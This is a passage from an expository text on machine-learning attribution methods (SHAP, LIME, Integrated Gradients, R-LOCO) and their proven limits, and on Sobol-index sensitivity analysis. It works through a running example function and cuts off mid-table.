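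Exact computation takes 2^d values of v, over a million for 20 features. KernelSHAP replaces the sum with a linear regression. It writes each set as a list z of ones and zeros, with |z| ones, and fits φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ to the values v(z) with weights

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|) ]

C(d, |z|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, so the fit must match the model exactly at both. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression over all sets gives exactly the Shapley values, which makes KernelSHAP a version of LIME with a particular choice of weights. In practice, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of the sets.

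As with Integrated Gradients, the correct total guarantees little about the output when only some of the features change. In the worked function, the six feature sets other than the empty and full ones have equal weight. The best fit, (1, 2, 2), is right for two of them and off by 2 for the other four. For example, if x1 and x2 keep their values and x3 varies, the fit gives 1 + 2 = 3, but the average output is 1.

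### Background data

KernelSHAP normally draws replacements for the missing features without regard to the values of the features it keeps, which produces *interventional* Shapley values. *Conditional* (or observational) Shapley values use only replacements that occur together with the kept values. The two are equal when the features are independent, as in the worked function. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares them.

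Interventional and conditional scores differ if we add a feature x4 that always equals x1 in the data but that the function doesn't use. At an input where all four features equal 1, interventional scores give x1 its full score of 1 and x4 a score of 0. Conditional scores give each of them ½, because knowing x4 reveals x1.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional averages as an approximation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that the interventional averages are the right quantity, because attribution is a causal question about the model. This is persuasive for someone changing inputs, since overwriting x4 has no effect on the output. However, interventional averages can include combinations of values that never occur.

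Occlusion measures how the prediction would change if a feature were forced to its baseline value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes interventional Shapley values this way, but the description is not accurate for SHAP. For example, forcing x2 to 0 at (1, 1, 1) lowers the output by 4, while the SHAP score for x2 is 2.

The scores also depend on which background the user picks. At (1, 1, 1) the worked function gives:

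| Background | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| The single input (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| The single input (−1, −1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The average output is 0 for both the uniform background from −1 to 1 and the single input (0, 0, −1), so the scores have the same total, but the individual scores differ. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference input, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

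Even two background samples from the same data can give different explanations. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026) kept the model and the input fixed and repeated KernelSHAP with new random draws of 100 background rows. One of their models was FT-Transformer, a neural network, which predicted serious payment problems from ten features in Give Me Some Credit, a data set of 45,000 borrowers. Its top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. KernelSHAP evaluated all 1,024 subsets of the ten features, so the difference came from the background rows.

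The scores moved little, but some were presumably so close that small shifts changed the features' ranking. On two smaller data sets, the top-ranked feature stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

Summarizing the training data with K-means clustering made the runs more repeatable, but it also changed the background. For a decision tree on the same borrowers, 89% of the explanations that used K-means differed notably in their top three features from explanations that used all the training data. Only 6% of the explanations that used random rows differed this much.

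Using more background rows reduces the variation but takes more compute, because each subset needs a forward pass for every row. With 1,024 subsets and 100 rows, one explanation takes about 100,000 passes. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one GPU to compute one explanation for each of 9,000 borrowers.

### Credit for features in inactive parts of a model

Amoukou and Brunel argue that SHAP and LIME have a deeper problem, which remains with independent features and exact computation. Their example is a function with a switch:

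f = x1 + x2 if x6 ≤ 0, and f = x3 + x4 if x6 > 0

For an input with x1 to x4 equal to 1 and x6 equal to −0.5, the function uses only x1 and x2. But if all features are uniform between −1 and 1, the exact Shapley values are ¾ each for x1 and x2 and ¼ each for x3 and x4. x3 gets ¼ because it comes before x6 in half the orderings. In those orderings, the switch x6 is still random when x3 is added, so x3 is active half the time and adds ½ on average. In the other orderings, x3 adds nothing.

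They prove a general formula for functions that are linear within box-shaped regions and extend the conclusion to ReLU networks, but the theorem doesn't cover the slanted borders that these networks' linear regions usually have. A feature that the model uses in no region gets a Shapley value of zero, so the misplaced credit goes only to features that are active in some other region.

LIME does the same when its neighborhood extends across the switch, because x3 then gets a coefficient equal to the weighted share of samples with x6 above 0. Amoukou and Brunel report an experiment on LIME rather than a theorem. In it, LIME gave x1 and x3 nonzero coefficients, although neither had an effect in either branch. An exact fit to independent samples would give them zero, so these coefficients probably reflect sampling noise.

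The credit for x3 is misleading if the user is only considering changes that keep x6 negative, because x3 then has no effect. If x6 may change too, x3 could matter a great deal. The score of ¼ mixes the two cases, and a reader can't recover either from it.

Their alternative is R-LOCO, short for Regional Leave Out COvariates. It trains one predictor with all the features and, for each feature, another without it, then records how much each case's prediction error increases without each feature. It clusters cases with similar increases and averages the increases within each cluster. A new input's scores are the averages of the nearest cluster. If a cluster lies entirely within one region of the function, the coefficients of other regions can't affect its averages.

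Amoukou and Brunel tested the methods on three artificial functions with switches. If k features were active at an input, they counted how many of them were among the method's top k, leaving out the switches themselves:

| Active features found | Linear terms | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| The same losses averaged over all cases | 50% | 50% | 50% |
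| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

The 41% for Shapley values is hard to reconcile with the theory. The linear function in that test is the switch function above. Its exact Shapley values are ¾·x1 and ¾·x2 for the active features and ¼·x3 and ¼·x4 for the inactive ones, so an inactive feature outranks an active one only if its value is more than three times as large. With uniform inputs, ranking features by exact Shapley values should therefore identify about 80% of the active ones. That would still be worse than R-LOCO, but the credit given to inactive features can't explain most of the reported gap between the two methods.

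They also tested R-LOCO on tree-based models fitted to real data, by setting the top-ranked features to zero and measuring the change in error. It beat the alternatives on a diabetes data set. On California house prices, it was best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better after that.

R-LOCO handles products of features poorly, as the table shows. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of x2 multiplied by the sign of x1. Leaving out either feature produces the same squared error whether x1 is positive or negative, so the clustering can't separate the two cases unless it also uses the sign of the error.

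R-LOCO also addresses changed inputs less directly than the methods its paper criticizes, because it works from a fixed table of inputs and predictions and never runs the original model on an altered input. For a loan applicant, its scores would show which information matters for predicting the model's decisions about similar people, but not whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval.

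### Reading a score as a statement about changed inputs

Here is what each score for x2 means at (1, 1, 1):

| Method | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, baseline 0 | 4 | Setting x2 to 0 and leaving x1 and x3 at 1 lowers the output by 4 |
| RISE, keeping each feature half the time | 2.5 | The output averages 2.5 over the masks that keep x2 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 1.8 | In the best linear fit to samples weighted toward (1, 1, 1), the output rises by 1.8 per unit of x2 |
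| SHAP, uniform background | 2 | Fixing x2 at 1 raises the average output by 2, averaged over the orders in which features can be fixed |

Only occlusion describes a single changed input. LIME and SHAP average over many changed inputs, and the average may not match the result for any one of them. For example, the SHAP score of 2 is the mean of 0 and 4.

Suppose a model outputs the probability of approval, and SHAP gives a rejected applicant's income a score of −0.2. Compared with the incomes in the background data, the applicant's income lowered that probability by 0.2 on average over the feature orderings. Doubling the income could raise the probability by more than 0.2, by less, or not at all.

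## What an attribution can establish about changed inputs

Three groups of researchers, each using different assumptions, have proved limits on what attribution methods can achieve. These limits bear on whether a better method than SHAP could predict the effect of doubling an applicant's income.

### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods all do the same kind of calculation. They fit a simple function g, in practice a linear one, to the model f over a neighborhood of altered inputs:

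g* = the g in G that minimizes E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

G is the set of simple functions, x₀ is the input to explain, ξ is a random alteration, and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in what they match:

| Method | Altered inputs | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x₀ plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus normal noise | Slopes |
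| C-LIME | x₀ plus normal noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Points just short of x₀ on the line from zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | All points on the line from zero to x₀ | Slopes |
| LIME | On/off masks, weighted by closeness to x₀ | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | On/off masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature off at a time | Drops in output |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to the features instead of switching them off.

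The equivalence is easy to check for SmoothGrad. Suppose g has slopes w, and the loss is the squared distance between w and the model's gradient at each noisy copy of the input. The w with the smallest average loss is the mean of those gradients, which is the SmoothGrad score.

The eight methods differ even for a linear model. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights, while the other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues recommend noise-based methods for continuous features, because on/off masks can miss how the model behaves between the two values. For sin(πx) at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, occlusion compares sin(π) with sin(0) and gives a score of zero, although the output reaches 1 at x = 0.5.

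Their *no-free-lunch theorem* concerns using g outside the neighborhood that produced it. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any function in G can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation g* is in its own neighborhood, its largest error is at least d(f, G) in some other neighborhood of x₀.

The proof uses the input where g* has its largest error. That error is at least d(f, G), because g* belongs to G and no function in G has a smaller worst-case error. The new neighborhood is the straight line from x₀ to that input.

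For the worked function, the linear forecast from the origin is off by 4 at (0, 1, 1), and no other linear function has a smaller worst-case error over the box. The product term is 4 at two opposite corners of the (x2, x3) square and −4 at the other two. A linear function's values have the same sum over each pair of opposite corners, so it is off by at least 4 at one or more corners.

The theorem matters less when the model is nearly linear, because d(f, G) is then small. The explanation may also fail worst on an input that nobody would ever consider. But the theorem still shows that no explanation is best until someone chooses which changed inputs matter.

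Han and colleagues also found in practice that the choice of perturbation can change which attribution method ranks best. They trained a small neural network to predict countries' life expectancy from 20 features and explained 100 of its predictions. Then they altered the features each method scored as least important, which should barely change the output. When they set those features to zero, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and the mask-based methods did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

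*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing local approximations at real data points, by checking how well explanations made for nearby inputs predict the model's output there. The more common test adds noise to the input being explained, which can favor explanations that closely fit the model's erratic behavior on off-distribution inputs.

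### Opposite models with identical scores

Some attribution methods can do no better than guessing at even the direction of an effect, such as whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a group of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the correct total, as already seen for Integrated Gradients and SHAP. It is *linear* if its scores for a sum of functions are the sums of its scores for each function.

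When a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + ..., SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give feature j a score equal to gⱼ at the input minus the average of gⱼ over the baseline. The score doesn't depend on the slope of gⱼ at the input.

The worked function shows what can go wrong. Replace x1 with B(x1), where B rises from 0 with slope 3 until x1 = 0.25 and then falls with slope 1. For negative values, let B(−x1) = −B(x1), so that B averages zero over the interval from −1 to 1, just as x1 does. With x2 = x3 = 1, the outputs are:

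| x1 | Original: x1 + 4·x2·x3 | Altered: B(x1) + 4·x2·x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |

At (0.5, 1, 1), SHAP with the uniform background and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both give the original and altered models the same scores, (0.5, 2, 2). But raising x1 raises the original model's output and lowers the altered model's.

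The general proof uses the same method. It starts with any behavior near the input, then changes the function farther away until its average over the baseline produces the required score. This requires the baseline to include values outside the neighborhood of interest and the class of possible models to be rich enough to contain the changed functions. Neural networks easily meet the second requirement.

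Now suppose someone uses the scores to test whether raising x1 raises the output. *Sensitivity* is the probability of correctly answering yes, in the worst case over all models where the output rises. *Specificity* is the probability of correctly answering no, in the worst case over all models where it doesn't. The original and altered models have identical scores, so the test must answer yes with the same probability p for both. It is right with probability p about the original and 1 − p about the altered model. Sensitivity is therefore at most p and specificity at most 1 − p, which gives

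specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A biased coin that lands on "yes" with probability p reaches this bound without using the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to the search for spurious features and to algorithmic recourse, which means finding changes that would get a person a different decision. A nonzero score doesn't show that the model responds to small changes in the feature, because a version of B that is flat around 0.5 could still give x1 a score of 0.5.

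The gradient isn't complete, and the theorem doesn't apply to it when the changes are small enough. At (0.5, 1, 1) the slope in x1 is 1 for the original model and −1 for the altered one, and the sign of a nonzero slope always gives the direction in which the output changes for a small enough step. But how small the step must be depends on the model, so someone who must fix it in advance, say at 10% of the applicant's income, gets no such guarantee. For example, a third model could have a slope of 1 at x1 = 0.5 and turn downward at 0.501.

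### The test on trained networks

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also reports experiments on trained networks, which might behave more predictably than the models in these proofs. The experiments covered eight datasets, with ten networks trained on each. Using 20 test examples, Bilodeau and colleagues moved features within 10% of their range and compared the networks' responses with the conclusions someone would draw from the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were near chance. Simpler local methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data, but all methods were near chance on images.

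SHAP's poor results probably have a second cause besides the complexity of the networks. In the worked function, the SHAP score of x1 equals x1, because SHAP compares the current value with the background average of 0. The score is therefore negative for half of all inputs, although raising x1 always raises the output. Anyone who takes a negative score to mean that raising the feature lowers the output would be wrong on those inputs, even for a straight line.

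For a linear model, the user can correct for this by dividing the score by the difference between the feature's value and its background average, which gives the slope. The altered function shows that no such correction works for models in general.

This explanation doesn't cover the image results, because the gradient gives a slope and also failed on images. Perhaps a 10% change already moves the input outside the region where an image network's slope applies.

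### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead to define the question precisely and then run the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. This takes little compute for questions about a single feature. For example, 101 forward passes are enough to check how the decision changes as an applicant's income rises to double its current level in steps of one percentage point, however many other features the model has.

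Covering every combination of changes in many features takes many more model evaluations. The guarantees that Bilodeau and colleagues prove require about 20,000 evaluations for ten features, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. So many are needed because the behavior in question may occur in only a small part of the neighborhood. If it occupies half the range of each feature, it fills 1/1,024 of the neighborhood for ten features and less than a millionth for 20, so random queries seldom find it. For an image with thousands of pixels, such a search is infeasible.

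But when there are few features, querying can take less compute than attribution. The KernelSHAP explanations of borrowers described earlier also covered ten features, and each took about 100,000 forward passes.

The computation grows exponentially because the guarantee must cover the worst case. Estimating an average takes much less computation. For instance, 10,000 random draws are enough to estimate the share of changed applications that a model would approve, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, regardless of the number of features. However, the estimate depends on the input distribution chosen for the changes.

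Another option is to train an attribution method on the question itself. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does this for the internal components of language models. The method learns to rank the components by importance, applying a form of activation patching to low-ranked components and adjusting the ranking to preserve the model's original behavior.

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their method. The method produces only an order, so adding a constant to every score makes no difference, and the user defines the loss that training minimizes. They consider the choice of loss much more important, and the worked example supports them. Two models with identical SHAP scores also have identical SHAP rankings, so using only the order wouldn't have helped. However, an order trained to answer one question may be a poor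 answer to any other.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues use a less demanding test in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026; a November revision of a 2025 paper). They ask whether the recipient of an explanation can learn anything from it about the model's other predictions that they couldn't work out from the explained prediction alone.

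Their definition starts with a class F of models that the recipient considers possible. The prediction f(x₀) narrows F to F_predict, the set of models that agree with that prediction. The explanation narrows F_predict to F_explain, the set of models that also fit the explanation. The definition then compares how many patterns of outputs the models in each set can produce on a finite random sample of other inputs. The explanation is *informative* if, for large enough samples, there is a positive probability that F_explain produces fewer patterns than F_predict.

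If the recipient knows that the model is linear, the gradient is informative, because the prediction and gradient at x₀ together determine the model completely. But the gradient becomes uninformative if the model may deviate from a straight line, even by arbitrarily small wiggles. This is because, for any finite sample of inputs, any such function can be given the required slope at x₀ by altering it only in a region too small to contain any of the sampled inputs.

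Günther and colleagues proved results of this kind for four types of explanation, including two not yet defined here, anchors and counterfactuals. An *anchor* is a rule, such as "income above $50,000 and no debts", together with the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same decision as x₀. A *counterfactual* is a changed input that gets a different decision. Several of the results concern decision trees, which sort inputs into boxes through a series of threshold questions and give one output per box. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions it uses for any input.

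| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with bounded gradients; polynomials | Functions with bounded gradients that also change at a bounded rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP with interventional averages | Trees of unlimited depth, even sums of one-feature trees | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
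| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with a known maximum rate of change, if the recipient also learns the score |
| Nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

The SHAP result holds even though SHAP uses the model's outputs far from x₀, because its scores at x₀ depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. With continuous features, a random sample almost surely contains no such inputs. A deep enough tree can put each sampled input in its own tiny box, give that input any output, and still have the same SHAP scores at x₀. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K boxes, so a large sample can use them all up and leave no freedom to adjust the scores.

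SHAP can be uninformative even for simple models if the features depend on each other. Günther and colleagues give the example of two features that are always equal in the data. SHAP also runs the model on unequal pairs, so altering the model's outputs for those pairs can change the scores without affecting any prediction on real data.

The nearest counterfactual establishes that every input closer to x₀ gets the original decision, but practical search algorithms usually can't guarantee finding it. Any other counterfactual establishes the decision only at a single point, unless the recipient knows how fast the model's score can change. If the score at the counterfactual exceeds the decision threshold by s and changes by at most L per unit of distance, the new decision holds for all inputs within a distance of s/L from the counterfactual.

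The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, except anchors whose boxes overlap. This matters because people often combine local explanations into a description of the whole model. *How to Safely Discard Features Based on Aggregate SHAP Values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes the common practice of averaging each feature's absolute SHAP scores over the data and discarding features with low averages. In the worked function, this average is 0.5 for all three features, yet moving x2 alone can change the output by as much as 8, and moving x1 alone by at most 2.

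### Worst cases and trained models

All these negative results depend on the existence of some awkward model, and one could object that training never produces one. A related problem is that Günther and colleagues' definition requires certainty.

Suppose an anchor reports that a bank's model approves 95% of applicants with incomes above $50,000. A real bank has its model before the applicants arrive, so if 100 applicants are a random sample of those covered by the rule, the model will approve about 95 of them. The anchor still counts as uninformative because, for any 100 such applicants, some deep tree fits the anchor and rejects them all, though which tree does so depends on who the applicants are. SHAP scores also contain statistical information, because subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the model's average output.

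Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their theory to future work, so for now "uninformative" means that the explanation can't guarantee anything about particular changed inputs. This limitation is serious for an applicant with one specific change in mind, but less so for someone looking for bugs in a model. Günther and colleagues consider explanations useful for debugging and exploring data.

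The positive results show what would be enough for a guarantee. Suppose the output rises with slope s at the input, and the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance. By the earlier bound on the linear forecast's error, any step in that direction shorter than 2s/β increases the output. This also removes the weakness in how the gradient avoids the impossibility theorem, because the same step size works for every model with that slope and bound.

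However, the guaranteed distance can be tiny. In the earlier sigmoid example, the slope is 0.013 at x = 1 and changes by up to 19 per unit of distance, so the guarantee covers a step of only about 0.001, even though the output rises everywhere.

ReLU networks don't meet the condition, because their slopes jump at the borders between linear regions. Günther and colleagues show that it is also enough for the gradient to be stable around the input being explained. The radius within which a ReLU network's derivatives provably stay the same, described in the discussion of gradients, would provide this local stability.

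A limit on tree depth may be too high to help. Many widely used models add up hundreds of trees, and a sum of 500 trees of depth 6 can be equivalent to a single tree of depth 3,000. The proof that SHAP is informative requires more sampled inputs than the tree has boxes, and this tree could have as many as 2^3,000 boxes.

The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues are the best evidence on whether ordinary training avoids the problem. It evidently doesn't for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which performed near chance on networks that nobody had designed to make them fail. The gradient did better on some tables, which suggests that those networks were smooth enough for their slopes to remain accurate over a tenth of a feature's range. But the experiments tested only small changes, so they don't show how often the gradient would be right about a doubled income.

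Applicants usually can't tell how smooth or simple a bank's model is. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that whoever provides an explanation should also state where it holds. In its example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects a loan application, and the card advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. According to the card, any larger amount would also work as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and housing and other loans make no difference. The card also warns that a change in other features, such as job or number of dependents, could lead to another rejection.

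Such a card covers a region of changed inputs, rather than the single changed input that the counterfactual covers. The region is easy to find for a tree because its decisions are constant within each box. For a neural network, the provider would need either a proven bound on how fast the output changes or many queries.

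## Sobol indices and the Morris method: how simulators are analysed

Anyone who queries a model over a whole region has to choose which input values to try. People who build simulators have usually set every input to its best estimate, then moved one input at a time to the top and bottom of its range. The results are easy to read because any change in the output must come from the one input that moved.

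The method gives misleading results on the example function x1 + 4·x2·x3. From (0, 0, 0), it misses the interaction between x2 and x3, so only x1 seems to matter. From (1, 1, 1), x2 seems four times as important as x1.

Pianosi, Sarailidis and colleagues (2026), in *Towards global sensitivity analysis of large-scale flood loss models*, describe two weaknesses in how insurers test their flood models. Changing one input at a time misses interactions between inputs, and the results hold only for the chosen starting point.

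### The geometric argument

Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni put a number on how little such a design explores, in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Rescale each of the d inputs so that its range has length 1. The possible combinations then fill a d-dimensional cube. A design that moves one input at a time from the center never goes further than ½ from it, so every run lies inside the ball of radius ½ that just touches the cube's faces. The ball's share of the cube is

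π^(d/2) / (2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share falls quickly as inputs are added:

| Number of inputs | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.0000025% |

The runs cover even less than the ball, since they lie only on the d lines through its center. In the rest of the cube, outside the ball, several inputs are far from their central values at once. In *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016), Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs, so an analyst who moves one input at a time would never see the explosion.

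The volume alone doesn't make an analysis wrong. If a function is a sum of single-input functions, sweeping each input over its range determines the output everywhere, even with a thousand inputs. The geometry therefore shows how much of the input space could contain undetected interactions, not whether any exist. In practice, the problem is that the runs can't show when interactions have been missed. Every run of the worked function from the origin is also consistent with the simpler function f = x1.

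Sweeps are still useful despite this criticism. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that plotting the output as one input varies across its full range shows the shape of that input's effect, including curves and thresholds. Global indices usually reduce this shape to one number.

Moving inputs in pairs partly solves the problem. It would find the interaction in the example function, but ten inputs make 45 pairs, and each pair needs its own grid of runs. The inputs outside the pair also stay at their central values.

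### How common the mistake is

*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina et al., 2019) reviewed some of the most-cited papers on sensitivity analysis in 19 fields, published from 2012 to 2017. Of the 280 papers kept for the review, 41% used a global method, 34% varied one input at a time, and the other 25% either didn't make their method clear or contained no sensitivity analysis. 61% of the models were clearly nonlinear and 7% were clearly linear.

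The share of these analyses that are wrong depends on how the unclear cases are counted. The abstract says that 42% of the papers fail to explore the inputs properly. The conclusion gives a range from just over 20%, if every model of unknown form is linear, to 65%. Saltelli's 2016 article put the figure at 96% for 2014, but that estimate came from searching papers' text for the names of known global methods, which misses simple ones such as plotting the output of random runs against each input. The lower figures are more believable because they come from people who read the papers, but they are still high for work that other researchers copy.

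Researchers in some fields still vary one input at a time. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 papers that value the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment. Two thirds varied one input at a time, 22% varied two, and only four papers used global analysis. Kozlova and Yeomans note that models in this field routinely multiply a price by a quantity, so those inputs interact. Their sample included only papers that mention sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords, and most papers in the field don't.

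Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons the habit persists. Many modelers have little statistical training and imitate highly cited papers. Changing many inputs at once also makes a simulator more likely to crash, which is annoying but useful for finding bugs. An honest global analysis may also produce an embarrassingly wide range of outputs. A client who commissioned a cost-benefit study may not want to hear that the project could bring either a large gain or a large loss.

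### Splitting a function into separate effects

Sobol indices are built on Hoeffding's decomposition, which *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* writes out for a function of n inputs:

f = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + ... 

The sums continue up to one term that involves every input. Many such splits are possible, so a rule has to fix the terms. Write E[f | xᵢ] for the average output when xᵢ stays at a given value and all the other inputs vary. Then

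- f₀ = E[f], the overall average
- fᵢ = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀
- fᵢⱼ = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀

and so on. Each term contains only what the smaller terms leave unexplained.

The worked function is already split this way, with f₁ = x1 and f₂₃ = 4·x2·x3. The term f₂ is zero because x3 averages to 0, so 4·x2·x3 also averages to 0 for any fixed x2, and f₃ is zero for the same reason.

The rule has a useful consequence. Every term except f₀ averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Take the product of f₂ and f₂₃ in a general function. If x2 stays fixed while x3 varies, f₂ is constant and f₂₃ averages to zero, so the product averages to zero as well. The same happens for any two different terms. When we square f − f₀ and average it to get the variance, all the cross products therefore vanish:

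Var(f) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + ...

Here Vᵢ is the variance of fᵢ, and Vᵢⱼ is the variance of fᵢⱼ. This step needs independent inputs, because otherwise the terms can be correlated and their variances no longer sum to the total variance.

An input that is uniform between −1 and 1 has variance 1/3, so V₁ = 1/3. The product term has variance 16 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 16/9. Their sum is 19/9.

### First-order and total Sobol indices

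Dividing each of these variances by the total gives the Sobol indices. The *first-order index* of an input is its share of the output variance by itself:

Sᵢ = Vᵢ / Var(f) = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

The *total index* adds the shares of all the terms that contain the input:

Tᵢ = (Vᵢ + Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ + ...) / Var(f) = E[Var(f | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

The last expression describes an experiment: fix every input except xᵢ, see how much the output still varies, and average the result over the places where the others could be fixed. For the worked function the indices are:

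| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.158 | 0 | 0 | 0.158 |
| Total | 0.158 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 1.842 |

The total indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts once for x2 and again for x3.

Reporting only the first-order indices leads to the same mistake as moving one input at a time from the origin. The indices for x2 and x3 are still zero, even though all the inputs varied together over their full ranges. Sampling the whole cube is necessary but not enough, because averaging over the other inputs can hide an input's effect.

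First-order indices add up to 1 only if there are no interactions, so the missing 0.842 must come from interactions. *Predictability of infectious disease outbreak severity* interprets its results the same way for a simulator of chikungunya outbreaks. The full Sobol method would have required too many new runs, so the study approximated the first-order indices from existing runs. The gap between their sum and 1 measures how much interaction there is, but not which inputs are involved.

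Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, compared several global methods for non-specialist researchers and found both kinds of Sobol index easy to interpret, though the two have different uses. The first-order index is the share of variance that would disappear, on average, if an input's true value were known, so it helps researchers decide what to measure next. The total index shows which inputs they can safely ignore. If it is zero, fixing the input at any value in its range doesn't affect the output.

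In the worked function, someone who could measure only one input should choose x1, although its total index is the smallest. Learning that x2 is 0 would cut the output variance from 19/9 to 1/3, but learning that it is 1 would raise the variance to 17/3. Averaged over all values of x2, the remaining variance is still 19/9. Learning x2 and x3 together would remove 84% of the variance. Treating the pair as a single input shows this directly, since its first-order index is 0.842.

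### The indices depend on the ranges

A Sobol index describes a function together with an input distribution. If each input of the worked function runs from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, the indices become:

| Range of every input | | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | First-order | 0.158 | 0 | 0 |
| | Total | 0.158 | 0.842 | 0.842 |
| 0 to 1 | First-order | 0.097 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| | Total | 0.097 | 0.516 | 0.516 |

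The function is the same, but x3 is now always positive, so raising x2 never lowers the output, and x2 has a clear effect of its own. The share of the variance due to interactions falls from 84% to 13%.

Choosing the input ranges is often the hardest part. Pianosi and colleagues call this problem "uncertainty about the uncertainties", because the analyst may not know which variations in an input are reasonable. In *Why exposure matters for flood risk uncertainty*, JBA Risk Management varied five components of its flood model together for Queensland, Australia. The most influential was the damage ratio, which converts flood depth into expected loss. If the damage ratio had been given a narrower range, another component could have ranked first.

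### Estimating the indices with two tables of inputs

Simulators and networks don't come with formulas for their variances, so we have to estimate the indices from runs. The obvious way to estimate Var(E[f | xᵢ]) is to choose, say, 1,000 values of xᵢ and average 1,000 runs at each, but this takes a million runs for every input.

A cleverer scheme reuses runs:

1. Draw N random inputs and write them in a table A, with one input per row and one column per feature. Draw N more for a table B.
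2. For each feature i, make a hybrid table Aᵢ by copying A and replacing its column i with column i of B.
3. Run the model on every row of every table.

A and B take N runs each, and the d hybrid tables take another N each. The total is N(d + 2).

Jansen's estimators, named after the statistician Michiel Jansen, turn these outputs into indices:

Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A) − f(Aᵢ)]² / Var(f)

Sᵢ ≈ 1 − (1/2N) Σ [f(B) − f(Aᵢ)]² / Var(f)

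Each sum runs over the rows of the tables. The estimators work because half the squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution equals, on average, the variance of that distribution. Matching rows of A and Aᵢ agree in every feature except i, so half the squared difference between their outputs estimates the variance that feature i causes when the others are fixed. This is the numerator of the total index. Matching rows of B and Aᵢ agree only in feature i, so half the squared difference between their outputs estimates the variance that remains when feature i is fixed. Dividing this by the total variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives the first-order index.

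Here is one row for the worked function:

| Table | Input (x1, x2, x3) | Output | Half squared difference from A | Half squared difference from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | | |
| B | (−0.2, 1, 0.25) | 0.8 | | |
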